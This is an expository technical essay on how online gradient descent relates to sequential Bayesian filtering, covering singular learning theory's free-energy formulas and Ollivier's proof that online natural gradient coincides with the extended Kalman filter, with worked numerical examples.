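# Gradient descent as approximate sequential Bayesian filtering

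## What would it mean for a training run to be Bayesian updating?

Bayesian filtering is a family of methods for estimating an unknown quantity from observations that arrive one at a time. A filter keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the quantity, revises that distribution after each observation, and then discards the observation. Gradient descent trains a neural network by changing its numerical settings, called parameters or weights, in small steps that reduce the error on the current examples.

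Gradient descent and Bayesian filtering were developed in different fields, and a gradient-descent run normally ends with a single setting of the parameters rather than a distribution over them. Yet some forms of online gradient descent, which process examples one at a time, do the same arithmetic as a Bayesian filter with a Gaussian distribution, and other forms come close. This matters in practice because statisticians have precise formulas for how a Bayesian learner improves with more data, but those formulas would apply to a neural network only if its training stayed close to the exact Bayesian sequence. Single-pass training, which uses each example for only one update, is the natural place to look for this.

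### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A probabilistic model assigns a probability p(x | θ) to each possible observation x, for every value of the parameter θ. In a neural network θ is the whole list of weights, and the model assigns probabilities to outputs once it has an input. With x fixed and θ free to vary, p(x | θ) is the likelihood. Bayesian inference starts from a prior π(θ), a distribution that expresses which parameter values are plausible before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of every observation. Dividing by a constant, so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior:

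p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = π(θ) · p(x₁ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) / p(x₁, …, xₙ)

The constant in the denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the whole dataset.

Nothing in this formula requires the data to arrive together. After t − 1 observations the posterior already contains the prior and the first t − 1 likelihoods, so the next observation adds one more factor:

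p(θ | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ p(θ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | θ)

In exact Bayesian filtering, each posterior becomes the prior for the next step. After t examples, the posterior is therefore proportional to the original prior times the product of all t likelihoods. Since the order of the factors doesn't change a product, the examples can arrive in any order, and the filter still ends with the full posterior for n = t, the same one that would be computed from all t examples at once. *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (2025) proves this with the same argument for a model that learns from a stream without storing past data.

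The argument requires the observations to be independent once θ is fixed. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) states the condition as exchangeability, meaning that reordering the data leaves their joint probability unchanged. It also notes that Jeffrey's rule, an alternative rule for revising beliefs when the evidence is itself uncertain, can give different results when the evidence is reordered.

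Exact updating also needs a posterior that a computer can store. Conjugate priors and likelihoods provide one, because the posterior stays in the same family as the prior. According to *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025), exact updating is rarely tractable otherwise, so online Bayesian methods replace each updated posterior with a simpler distribution and use that as the next prior. The distribution the algorithm holds, called the sequential posterior, can drift from the full posterior. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime* that this drift is hard to undo. The algorithm never sees old observations again, so an early error can propagate through all the later updates.

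### A running mean as gradient descent

Online gradient descent needs a loss for each example, usually the negative log-likelihood ℓₜ(θ) = −log p(xₜ | θ), and a step size ηₜ, also called the learning rate. Its update is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ · (gradient of ℓₜ at θₜ₋₁)

The simplest case in which this rule matches exact Bayesian updating is estimating an unknown mean. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation equals the unknown mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. In Gaussian problems, precisions (inverse variances) add. The prior and each observation contribute a precision of 1, so the posterior precision after t observations is t + 1. The posterior mean is the sum of the observations divided by t + 1.

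Suppose the data are 2, 4 and 3. The posterior means are 2/2 = 1, 6/3 = 2 and 9/4 = 2.25, and the posterior variances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Gradient descent can produce exactly the same means. The loss on an observation x is ½(θ − x)² plus a constant, so its gradient is θ − x. Starting at 0, with step size 1/(t + 1) on the t-th observation, the estimate moves half of the way to 2 and reaches 1, then a third of the way from 1 to 4 and reaches 2, and finally a quarter of the way from 2 to 3 and reaches 2.25.

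Practitioners rarely shrink the step this way, so we repeat the calculation with a constant step of 1/2 and then run both rules on the data in reverse order.

| Step size | Estimates for the order 2, 4, 3 | Estimates for the order 3, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 1, 2, 2.25 | 1.5, 2.33, 2.25 |
| 1/2 throughout | 1, 2.5, 2.75 | 1.5, 2.75, 2.375 |

The exact rule, whose step shrinks, ends at 2.25 in either order because it gives the prior mean of 0 and each of the three observations a weight of 1/4 in the final answer. The constant step ends at 2.75 or 2.375, depending on which number came last, because it gives the latest observation a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the earliest observation and the starting value 1/8 each.

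This second rule is still a filter, but for a different problem. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) shows that a constant step corresponds to fading memory, where before each new observation the filter multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier ones by a factor below one. The filter's precision then stops growing. With a step of 1/2, it stays at 2, and the matching prior has variance 1/2 instead of the original problem's 1. With a step of 0.001, the total weight on past data never exceeds the equivalent of 1,000 examples, however long the stream. A step that shrinks like 1/√t falls in between, and the filter uses roughly the √t most recent observations. Only the 1/(t + 1) schedule gives a distribution for n = t. Ollivier also explains that people avoid this schedule because it is optimal only near the best parameter, and a run that starts far away makes slow progress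 with it.

### The Fisher matrix and Gaussian posteriors

The running mean is an exact Bayesian update because its log-likelihood is quadratic in θ. For other models, one can approximate the total log-likelihood near its peak by a quadratic, which makes the approximate posterior Gaussian. The inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, measures how tightly the data constrain each direction in parameter space.

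The Fisher matrix provides an estimate of it. It is the expected outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood:

J(θ) = E[ ∇log p(x | θ) · ∇log p(x | θ)ᵀ ]

where the expectation runs over observations x that the model itself would generate at θ. For smooth models J also equals the expected curvature of the loss. If a small move in some direction changes the predictions a lot, J is large in that direction and a few examples suffice to settle it. In the running-mean problem the gradient is x − θ, whose expected square is the noise variance, so J = 1. The posterior precision t + 1 is then t copies of J plus the 1 from the prior.

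The same count holds approximately in larger models. Each example adds about one Fisher matrix J to the precision, so the covariance after t examples is about J⁻¹/t. Scaling the gradient by this covariance means multiplying it by J⁻¹ and using a learning rate of 1/t. Online natural gradient takes steps of this form, using a running estimate of J. Ollivier proves that it matches the extended Kalman filter (EKF) step for step. The EKF is a recursive Gaussian approximation to the posterior that linearises the model at the current estimate.

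The Gaussian approximation has two limitations. First, a network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so any practical algorithm must compress it. Second, the posterior may be far from Gaussian. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that posteriors become Gaussian as data accumulate, but only for models that meet certain regularity conditions.

### Regular and singular models

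A model is regular if each function it can represent has one parameter setting and the Fisher matrix is invertible. Otherwise it is singular. Even a network with one input u and two weights in series, which predicts a·b·u with unit Gaussian noise on the output, is singular. The settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−3, −2) all give the same function. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the two weights is proportional to (b, a), so the Fisher matrix is a multiple of the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for every choice of weights. However much data there is, it can determine only the product ab, not the individual weights. If the true product is 6, the posterior concentrates along a hyperbola, and if the true product is 0, it concentrates along two crossing lines.

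*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) calls a model regular for a given data source if the expected loss has a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction there. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists artificial neural networks among the singular models, alongside mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models, and notes that their posteriors differ from any normal distribution.

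Counting parameters no longer measures the complexity of such a model. The replacement is the learning coefficient, written λ, which Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain through volume. Take all parameter settings whose expected loss lies within ε of the minimum, and ask how their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero. The general law is

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

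where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂² the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ the volume scales as the fourth root of ε, so λ = 1/4, and far more of the parameter space counts as nearly optimal at any small tolerance. In terms of information, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter when the permitted error halves.

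Watanabe gives a way to find λ and m for losses that are products of even powers, as these are. If the prior is positive at the minimum, a variable raised to the power 2k contributes 1/(2k). The smallest contribution is λ, and m is the number of variables that share it. The two-weight network with a true product of 0 has an expected excess loss proportional to a²b², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, so one with two weights would have λ = 1. Singular models have λ of at most d/2 under ordinary priors, though Jeffreys' prior, which vanishes at the singular points, is an exception. In harder cases, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a change of variables from algebraic geometry, brings the loss into product form.

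### The equilibrium formulas

The central quantity in the theory is the free energy F(n), the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood of n examples. A low free energy means that the model and prior assigned a high probability to the data. Let θ₀ be the best parameter, the one that minimises the expected loss L(θ) on fresh data, and let Lₙ(θ₀) be its average loss on the n training examples. For large n, Watanabe's expansion is

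F(n) = n·Lₙ(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term of bounded size

The leading term measures how well the best parameter fits, and λ log n is the price of having to find it. In a regular model the price is (d/2) log n, the penalty that the classical Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses to compare models. A companion formula concerns prediction. If the learner predicts the next example by averaging the model's probabilities over the posterior, its expected loss is

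E[G(n)] = L(θ₀) + λ/n + smaller terms

The expected excess over the best possible loss is thus about λ/n. After 10,000 examples, a regular model with 100 parameters, which has λ = 50, has an expected excess of about 0.005 per example. A singular model of the same size with λ = 10 would have an expected excess of about 0.001.

Both results are equilibrium asymptotics, meaning large-sample formulas that assume the parameters follow the full posterior. Furman and Lau explain the physics analogy behind the vocabulary, in which the loss is a potential energy and λ is the specific heat at low temperature. The proofs assume independent examples from one source, a loss that is an analytic function of θ, and a bounded parameter space. They also require a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratios, which holds if the model is regular or can represent the source exactly. If the model is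 singular and cannot represent the source exactly, the condition generally fails and the free energy can behave differently.

The λ/n formula depends on averaging over the posterior, whereas a trained network is a single parameter setting. Watanabe also works out the loss of another single setting, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which best fits the training data. Its excess loss is 1/(2n) times the largest squared fluctuation over all optimal parameters, and he gives this as a reason why Bayesian prediction does better in singular models.

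### Free energy as accumulated prediction loss

An exact identity ties the two formulas together, and it is also the bridge to sequential training. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a dataset is the probability of the first example, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

F(n) = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

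Each term is an exact Bayesian learner's loss on the next example before it updates on that example. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) describes the sum as the area under the training curve for a learner trained by Bayesian updates.

Before seeing the first of the three observations 2, 4 and 3, the learner predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, the prior variance plus the noise variance. The loss on the value 2 is 2.3 in natural-log units. The next prediction has mean 1 and variance 3/2, so the loss on the value 4 is 4.1. The last has mean 2 and variance 4/3, and the loss on the value 3 is 1.4. The total is 7.8. In reverse order the losses are 3.5, 3.2 and 1.1, which also add up to 7.8 because the marginal likelihood does not depend on order.

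The logarithm in the free energy also appears in this example. The predictive variance at step t is (t + 1)/t, which adds ½ log((t + 1)/t) to the loss. Over n steps these terms telescope to ½ log(n + 1). For large n this is approximately λ log n with λ = 1/2, the value for a regular model with one parameter.

Watanabe notes that, in general, the expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy, E[F(n + 1)] − E[F(n)]. Subtracting λ log n from λ log(n + 1) gives about λ/n. The multiplicity term changes by only (m − 1)/(n log n) per example, which is negligible. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches this derivation of the prediction formula for neural networks. Conversely, summing λ/t over t from 1 to n gives λ log n plus a constant. The subtraction is a heuristic, because small errors in an expansion of F(n) can still change by more than λ/n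 from one n to the next. Watanabe obtains λ/n separately, from the limiting shape of the posterior.

The identity holds only when the learner averages its predictions over the posterior. If it instead predicts with one parameter value drawn from its current posterior, Lyle and colleagues show that each expected loss rises by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) from that posterior to the next one. A learner that predicts with its current best estimate, as gradient descent does, also accumulates a different total loss. On the sequence 2, 4, 3, using the posterior means as point predictions with unit noise gives a total loss of 9.8, compared with 7.8 for the Bayesian predictions.

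The identity does not imply that models which train in fewer steps generalise better. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a model can need more steps to converge and still have the higher marginal likelihood, if it predicted the first examples better. The early terms of the sum depend heavily on the prior, and they stay in the total however good the later predictions become. For the same reason, as Watanabe observes, the model and prior with the lowest free energy need not be the pair with the lowest loss on the next example.

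### From exact posteriors to a real training run

A single pass through the data resembles a filter. Examples arrive in sequence, the algorithm uses each one once, and the loss on each new example, measured before the update, is the kind of prediction loss that the identity sums. This resemblance suggests the strong hypothesis that, after t examples, the state of the run reflects the full posterior for n = t. The running mean satisfies this hypothesis if the step is 1/(t + 1). But a neural network is nonlinear and singular, and its optimiser usually follows some other step schedule and tracks a single point in parameter space rather than a distribution.

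Some researchers already assume a looser version of this idea. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, acknowledge that most results of singular learning theory concern Bayesian posteriors over growing samples, and that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) need not find the most probable parameters under the posterior. Their working hypothesis is that SGD at step t favours parameters much as the posterior does for some sample size n that increases with t. They cite an experiment that some of them had run on small transformers that learned linear regression. The training runs first approached a general solution with a low estimated learning coefficient and later settled on a memorising solution with a higher one, the order in which a posterior would favour them as n grows. The experiment supports the predicted order but doesn't establish which n corresponds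 to which step. Lyle and colleagues prove their Bayesian interpretation of the area under the training curve for linear models and infinitely wide networks, but only conjecture a similar mechanism for SGD on ordinary networks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, still treats it as an open question which of the many algorithms that fit the data training selects.

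A training run would have to approximate Bayesian updating closely, because the Bayesian excess loss per example, λ/t, is small and shrinks. If the approximation added c/t to the loss on each example, cumulative excess loss would still grow logarithmically, but with coefficient λ + c instead of λ. If it added a constant amount per example, cumulative excess loss would grow linearly. This happens with the running mean with a constant step of 1/2. When the data have a fixed mean, the estimate keeps fluctuating around it with a variance of 1/3, which gives an excess loss of 1/6 per example. Over 1,000 examples that comes to about 167, compared with about ½ log 1,000, or 3.5, for the exact filter.

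## In what sense is the extended Kalman filter the same as natural gradient descent?

The Kalman filter estimates the hidden state of a changing system, such as the position of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. If the system is linear and the noise and prior are Gaussian, the filter computes the exact posterior. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) linearises a nonlinear system at the current estimate and then applies the same formulas. Training a neural network with the EKF means treating the weights as a hidden state that never changes and each training example as a noisy measurement of that state.

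Shun-ichi Amari proposed natural gradient descent in 1998 to make learning insensitive to how a model's parameters are expressed, for example to the units of each weight. When the parameter being estimated does not change over time, natural gradient descent and the extended Kalman filter give the same estimates at every step, because the filter's shrinking covariance equals the learning rate times the inverse of the running Fisher matrix.

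This is a match between two algorithms. How well either of them matches the exact posterior is a separate matter.

### The two algorithms side by side

A supervised model takes an input u and predicts an output. Write ŷₜ = h(θₜ₋₁, uₜ) for its prediction on the t-th example, where h can be a whole neural network. The filter holds a Gaussian with mean θₜ₋₁ and covariance Pₜ₋₁. Because the parameter is fixed, the filter's usual prediction step, which moves the state forward in time, leaves both unchanged. The filter then processes the observed output yₜ in three steps:

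Gain: Kₜ = Pₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ (HₜPₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ + Rₜ)⁻¹

Mean: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Kₜ(yₜ − ŷₜ)

Covariance: Pₜ = (I − KₜHₜ) Pₜ₋₁

Hₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights, taken at θₜ₋₁, and Rₜ is the covariance of the output noise. The bracket in the gain adds the uncertainty about the next output that comes from the weights, HₜPₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ, to the uncertainty that comes from noise, Rₜ. When the first term dominates, the gain is large and the filter changes the weights a lot to fit the new example, whereas it barely changes them when noise dominates. For the running mean, h(θ) = θ, so H = 1, and R is also 1. The variance before the t-th observation is 1/t, so the gain is 1/(t + 1), the step size that reproduced the exact posterior means.

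Online natural gradient uses the gradient gₜ of the loss ℓₜ at θₜ₋₁ and the Fisher matrix Fₜ for the single input uₜ. The algorithm is

Jₜ = (1 − γₜ) Jₜ₋₁ + γₜ Fₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ Jₜ⁻¹ gₜ

The rate γₜ sets how fast the running estimate Jₜ replaces old Fisher matrices with new ones, and ηₜ is the learning rate. Jₜ has to be an average because the Fisher matrix of the whole problem is an expectation over inputs, and an online algorithm processes inputs one at a time.

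### From the gain to a gradient step

Ollivier proves (Theorem 2) that the extended Kalman filter and natural gradient descent are identical when ηₜ = γₜ = 1/(t + 1) and Jₜ is identified with Pₜ⁻¹/(t + 1).

With Gaussian noise, the loss is ½(yₜ − ŷₜ)ᵀRₜ⁻¹(yₜ − ŷₜ), and its gradient with respect to the prediction ŷₜ is −Rₜ⁻¹(yₜ − ŷₜ). The prediction error yₜ − ŷₜ is therefore −Rₜ times this gradient, so the filter's correction, Kₜ times the error, equals −KₜRₜ times the gradient.

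The product KₜRₜ has a simple form. By its definition, Kₜ times the bracket HₜPₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ + Rₜ equals Pₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ. Moving one term to the other side gives

KₜRₜ = Pₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ − KₜHₜPₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ = (I − KₜHₜ)Pₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ = PₜHₜᵀ

By the chain rule, Hₜᵀ times the gradient with respect to the prediction is the gradient with respect to the weights, gₜ. The mean update becomes

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − Pₜ gₜ

This is a gradient step with the posterior covariance in place of a learning rate, so the update is larger in directions where the posterior variance is large and smaller where the data have already reduced it.

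The covariance update also simplifies if one writes it for the precision. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a sum of matrices, turns it into

Pₜ⁻¹ = Pₜ₋₁⁻¹ + HₜᵀRₜ⁻¹Hₜ

Engineers call this the information form of the filter. The added term is exactly Fₜ, because the Fisher matrix with respect to the prediction is Rₜ⁻¹, and Hₜ converts it into a Fisher matrix with respect to the weights.

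Now substitute Pₜ⁻¹ = (t + 1)Jₜ. The precision update reads (t + 1)Jₜ = tJₜ₋₁ + Fₜ, and dividing by t + 1 gives

Jₜ = (t/(t + 1)) Jₜ₋₁ + (1/(t + 1)) Fₜ

which is the natural-gradient average with γₜ = 1/(t + 1). In the mean update, Pₜ becomes Jₜ⁻¹/(t + 1), so ηₜ = 1/(t + 1) as well. If the two algorithms start from the same θ₀ with J₀ = P₀⁻¹, they agree after every example, on any data and for any network.

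### What the theorem requires

The output noise must come from an exponential family, with the network's output as its mean. In such a family, the log-density is a linear combination of fixed functions of y, plus a base term and a constant that makes the total probability one. Gaussians with known variance and the categorical distributions used in classification both qualify. For a classifier, the filter replaces yₜ with a vector that has a 1 in the position of the correct class, and Rₜ is the covariance of that vector under the predicted probabilities. The identity between error and gradient then holds as in the Gaussian case. The requirement applies only to the output layer and the loss, so the rest of the network can be any smooth function.

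The parameter must also be static, with no noise added between examples. The natural-gradient algorithm must update the Fisher matrix before the weights, so that each step uses information from the current example. Many implementations use a slightly older matrix, so they don't match the filter exactly.

Fₜ must be an average over outputs drawn from the model. Computing this average takes one backward pass per output component, which is a lot of computation for networks with many outputs, so there are two common shortcuts. One draws a single output from the model and uses its gradient, which gives an unbiased estimate. The other uses the gradient for the observed label, which gives a biased estimate. Ollivier remarks that people often confuse the two.

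The initial matrix J₀ can also be interpreted as the precision of the prior. A common initialization draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. Using this Gaussian as the prior suggests an initial Fisher matrix with n on its diagonal. Ollivier reports that this worked quite well in small-scale experiments but gives no figures.

### One logistic weight

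Suppose a model has a single weight θ and, given input u, predicts label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θu)) and label 0 otherwise. The prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first example has input 2 and label 1.

The filter predicts probability 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The noise variance of a yes-or-no label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the derivative of the prediction with respect to θ is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The gain is 0.5/(0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.25) = 1. The new mean is 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new variance is (1 − 1 × 0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

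Natural gradient descent starts with J₀ = 1. The gradient of the loss at θ = 0 is −1, and the example's Fisher information is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The average becomes J₁ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. With learning rate η₁ = ½, the weight moves from 0 to 0.5, and η₁/J₁ gives the same variance of 0.5.

The exact posterior is proportional to the prior times the logistic curve. Numerical integration puts its mean at about 0.61 and its variance at about 0.63. The filter's mean is too low and its variance is too small. One reason is that the filter measured the curvature of the log-likelihood at the old estimate, θ = 0, where the curvature is greatest. The Fisher information of the same example is only 0.79 at θ = 0.5, but the filter keeps the value of 1 that it has already added. The exact posterior is also skewed to the right, which a Gaussian cannot represent. The posterior's peak, at about 0.52, is closer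 to the filter's estimate than its mean is.

A second example with the same input brings out more differences.

| Labels in order | EKF and natural gradient: mean, variance | Exact posterior: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| 1, 1 | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.87, 0.51 |
| 1, 0 | −0.02, 0.36 | 0, 0.40 |
| 0, 1 | 0.02, 0.36 | 0, 0.40 |

The exact posterior does not depend on the order of the labels, but the filter's mean depends on it slightly, because the filter linearises at different points for each order. After two examples, the filter's variance is 0.36 whatever the labels were, because the Fisher information depends only on the input and the current estimate. The exact variance is 0.51 if the labels agree and 0.40 if they conflict.

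The second example also shows why the theorem's conditions matter. For the order 1, 0, a version of natural gradient that updates the weight before the Fisher average divides by J₁ = 1 instead of J₂ = 0.93, and ends at 0.01 instead of −0.02. Another version uses the squared gradient for the actual label as its Fisher term. That term is 2.14 instead of 0.79, because the label was unexpected and so has a large gradient. This makes the precision too large and the step too short, and the weight ends at 0.15.

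These discrepancies vanish for a model that is linear in its weights with Gaussian noise, because the derivative Hₜ is the same at every θ. It does not matter where the filter linearises, and the EKF gives the full posterior exactly. For any other model, by the theorem, natural gradient at rate 1/(t + 1) reproduces the EKF, including its errors. Those errors may or may not fade over a long stream, depending on conditions on the model and the starting point that the theorem doesn't cover.

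### Learning rate as memory length

Step sizes other than 1/(t + 1) also have a filter behind them. Ollivier's Proposition 3 gives the general rule, of which the constant step for the running mean was one case. Fading memory amounts to dividing the covariance by a retention factor ρₜ between 0 and 1 before each new example, which discounts the prior along with the data. The precision update becomes

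Pₜ⁻¹ = ρₜ Pₜ₋₁⁻¹ + Fₜ

Substituting Pₜ⁻¹ = Jₜ/ηₜ and requiring the result to be a running average gives γₜ = ηₜ and

ρₜ = ηₜ₋₁/ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁

We can also derive the learning rate from the retention factors ρₜ. Let Sₜ be the total weight the filter gives to the examples seen so far, with the newest given weight 1. Then Sₜ = ρₜSₜ₋₁ + 1, and the learning rate is ηₜ = 1/Sₜ. So 1/ηₜ is how many examples' worth of evidence the filter currently holds.

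| Learning rate ηₜ | Retention factor ρₜ | Total weight 1/ηₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 1 | t + 1 |
| 1/(t + 100) | 1 | t + 100, where the prior counts as 100 examples |
| 2/(t + 2) | t/(t + 1) | t/2 + 1 |
| 1/√t | about 1 − 1/√t | √t |
| 0.001 throughout | 0.999 | 1,000 |

With a constant rate of 0.001, an example's weight halves every 693 steps and falls to a thousandth of its original value after about 6,900.

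If no example counts more than once, the recursion for Sₜ also limits the growth of total weight to 1 per step. A schedule that lowers the learning rate faster than this limit allows has a retention factor above 1. Suppose a natural-gradient run has settled at a rate of 0.01 and someone halves it to 0.005 in a single step. The total weight jumps from 100 to 200 after one new example, so ρₜ is 1.99, and the corresponding filter weights its old evidence almost twice as heavily. The covariance drops suddenly because of the schedule, not because of new data. A schedule with such drops isn't a fading memory, and its implied covariance would be too small to be a posterior for the data the run has seen.

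Fading memory avoids the slow progress of the 1/(t + 1) schedule from a distant starting point, and Ollivier cites reports that it often improves results when the data do not truly follow the model. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of the need to forget older data. The state of its aircraft navigation filter includes the weights of a small neural network, which learns in flight to subtract the aircraft's own magnetic field from the sensor readings. Hager and colleagues note that if the weights are treated as static, the covariance shrinks with every measurement until the gain vanishes and learning stops, even though the aircraft's field keeps changing. They therefore add a fixed amount of noise to every weight at each step. Each update is still a gradient step scaled by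 the covariance, but the exact match in Proposition 3 requires noise proportional to the current covariance, so fixed noise leads to a different family of optimisers.

Forgetting reduces accuracy if the target is fixed. In *Incremental Least Squares Methods and the Extended Kalman Filter*, Bertsekas (1996) gives an example in which a filter cycles forever through two readings of one number. If the readings are 0 and 1 and the retention factor is ½, the estimate ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3 and never reaches the average. A constant natural-gradient step of ½ gives the same oscillation. Bertsekas suggests starting with a low retention factor, for speed, and raising it towards 1. He also proves, under some smoothness conditions, that if the retention factor in the k-th pass over the data differs from 1 by at most a constant divided by k, and the estimates stay bounded, then every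 limit point of the estimates is a stationary point of the least squares problem. In terms of learning rates, this allows a schedule that is larger than 1/t by a constant factor, but not one that decays more slowly than 1/t.

The rule γₜ = ηₜ follows from the same approximation. The filter approximates the past log-likelihood by a quadratic, whose slope enters through the gradient steps and whose curvature enters through Jₜ. Fading memory discounts both equally, so they need the same rate. In practice, Ollivier does not insist on equal rates. Jₜ has far more entries than the gradient, so averaging it over a longer past may give a steadier estimate, and large models never use the exact Fisher matrix.

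### Keeping the prior

Fading memory also discounts the prior. The prior's weight falls exponentially in the number of steps at a constant learning rate, and exponentially in √t at a learning rate of 1/√t. This is a drawback because a filter that relies on few examples needs a prior more than one that uses them all.

Ollivier's Proposition 4 repairs this by having the filter forget only the data. Let the prior be Gaussian with mean m₀ and covariance Σ₀, and let it count as n₀ observations permanently. At each step the discounting would remove a fraction 1 − ρₜ of the prior's weight, so the filter puts that fraction back. The corresponding natural-gradient step is

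θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ (Jₜ + ηₜn₀Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹ [ gₜ + (1 − ρₜ)n₀Σ₀⁻¹(θₜ₋₁ − m₀) ]

Both extra terms are familiar from neural-network training. The term in square brackets is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards m₀, usually zero. The term next to Jₜ is Fisher regularisation, a positive matrix that keeps the inverse from becoming very large in directions the data barely constrain. Practitioners normally choose the strengths of these terms by trial and error, separately from the learning rate. In the Bayesian version, the learning rate, the prior and n₀ determine both strengths.

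For a neuron with 100 inputs, the prior variance is 0.01 per weight. If the learning rate is a constant 0.001 and the prior counts as one observation, the regularisation adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, and weight decay adds 0.1 times each weight to that weight's gradient. With a learning rate of 1/(t + 1), the weight decay disappears, because ρₜ = 1 and the filter never loses any of the prior. These recommendations come from the algebra. Ollivier did not test Proposition 4, and he says it is unclear how well its values work when the Fisher matrix is only approximate.

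### Earlier partial results

Most of the ideas involved existed long before 2017. *Training Multilayer Perceptrons with the Extended Kalman Algorithm*, by Singhal and Wu (1989), is an early example of treating a network's weights as the static state of an EKF, with a Gaussian prior over them. They compared the filter with backpropagation, using plain gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.1, on two artificial problems with two-dimensional inputs and 1,000 training points. On one problem, a version of exclusive-or in which opposite quadrants of the plane share a label, backpropagation never found the right solution. The filter found it from 6 of 10 random starts with three hidden units and from 9 of 10 with four, but failed with two.

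The comparison counts iterations, although a filter iteration takes much more computation than a gradient step. The covariance also loses its Bayesian interpretation, because it becomes far narrower than the posterior for 1,000 examples. Singhal and Wu allowed up to 2,000 sweeps over the same 1,000 points, which counts each point many times, and they reduced the assumed output noise during training, which gave later sweeps still more weight. They did not mention the natural gradient. According to *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026), neither did other EKF training work of that period, which never went beyond networks with a few thousand parameters.

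For least squares problems, Bertsekas described the EKF as an incremental version of the Gauss–Newton method, which repeatedly replaces a nonlinear model by its linear approximation and solves the resulting least squares problem. A full Gauss–Newton iteration linearises the model at the same point for every example, whereas the EKF linearises it at the current estimate for each one. The two give the same result if the model is linear. With Gaussian output noise, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the Fisher matrix, so his formulas already contain the natural gradient, though he didn't call it that. He also showed that if the EKF cycles through the data repeatedly without down-weighting earlier examples, it behaves like a gradient method whose step is of order 1/k in the k-th pass.

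His analysis assumes nothing about how the data arose. He concludes that the filter will typically find a least squares solution even when least squares is the wrong criterion for the real problem. So good convergence of the mean is not evidence that the covariance describes real uncertainty.

Lennart Ljung and Torsten Söderström went furthest towards unification in their 1983 book *Theory and Practice of Recursive Identification*, where they wrote that "there is only one recursive identification method". They reasoned that, near an optimum, every good second-order method adds the new example's curvature to a running total, then scales its step by the inverse of that total. Ollivier notes that online natural gradient fits within their framework. But by this argument, different algorithms agree only for linear models, or approximately, close to the optimum. Theorem 2 holds exactly from the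 first example, however far the weights are from the optimum. Ollivier says that it follows from the information form by fairly direct manipulations, but that he found no earlier work stating it.

### A moving state

The theorem shows that natural gradient descent is a special case of the EKF in which the state is static, but most Kalman filters track a state that changes. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (Ollivier, 2019) extends the result to systems with known dynamics, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, uₜ). The starting state of such a system determines its whole trajectory, and each trajectory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The trajectory can therefore serve as the parameter of a statistical model. After each observation, natural gradient descent updates the entire estimated trajectory, and the updated trajectory's value at time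 t is exactly the EKF's estimate of the state at time t. When f is the identity, the state is static and this result reduces to the earlier theorem.

The result requires the noise in the dynamics to be proportional to the filter's current covariance, which is again fading memory. If the noise adds a fraction α of the covariance at each step, the learning rate converges to α/(1 + α). For α = 1 this is ½, the constant step from the running-mean example. As α grows, the rate approaches 1, and the filter moves to the best fit for the latest observation alone. Noise of the same size in every coordinate would not work, because its effect depends on the coordinate system, whereas the natural gradient direction is the same in all of them. The individual steps do depend on the coordinates, by an amount of the order of the squared learning rate, and the match is exact only if one describes each trajectory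 by its current state.

The trajectory view also does not give a convergence proof for the EKF, because the standard theory of stochastic gradient descent assumes independent examples, and successive observations of a moving system are not independent.

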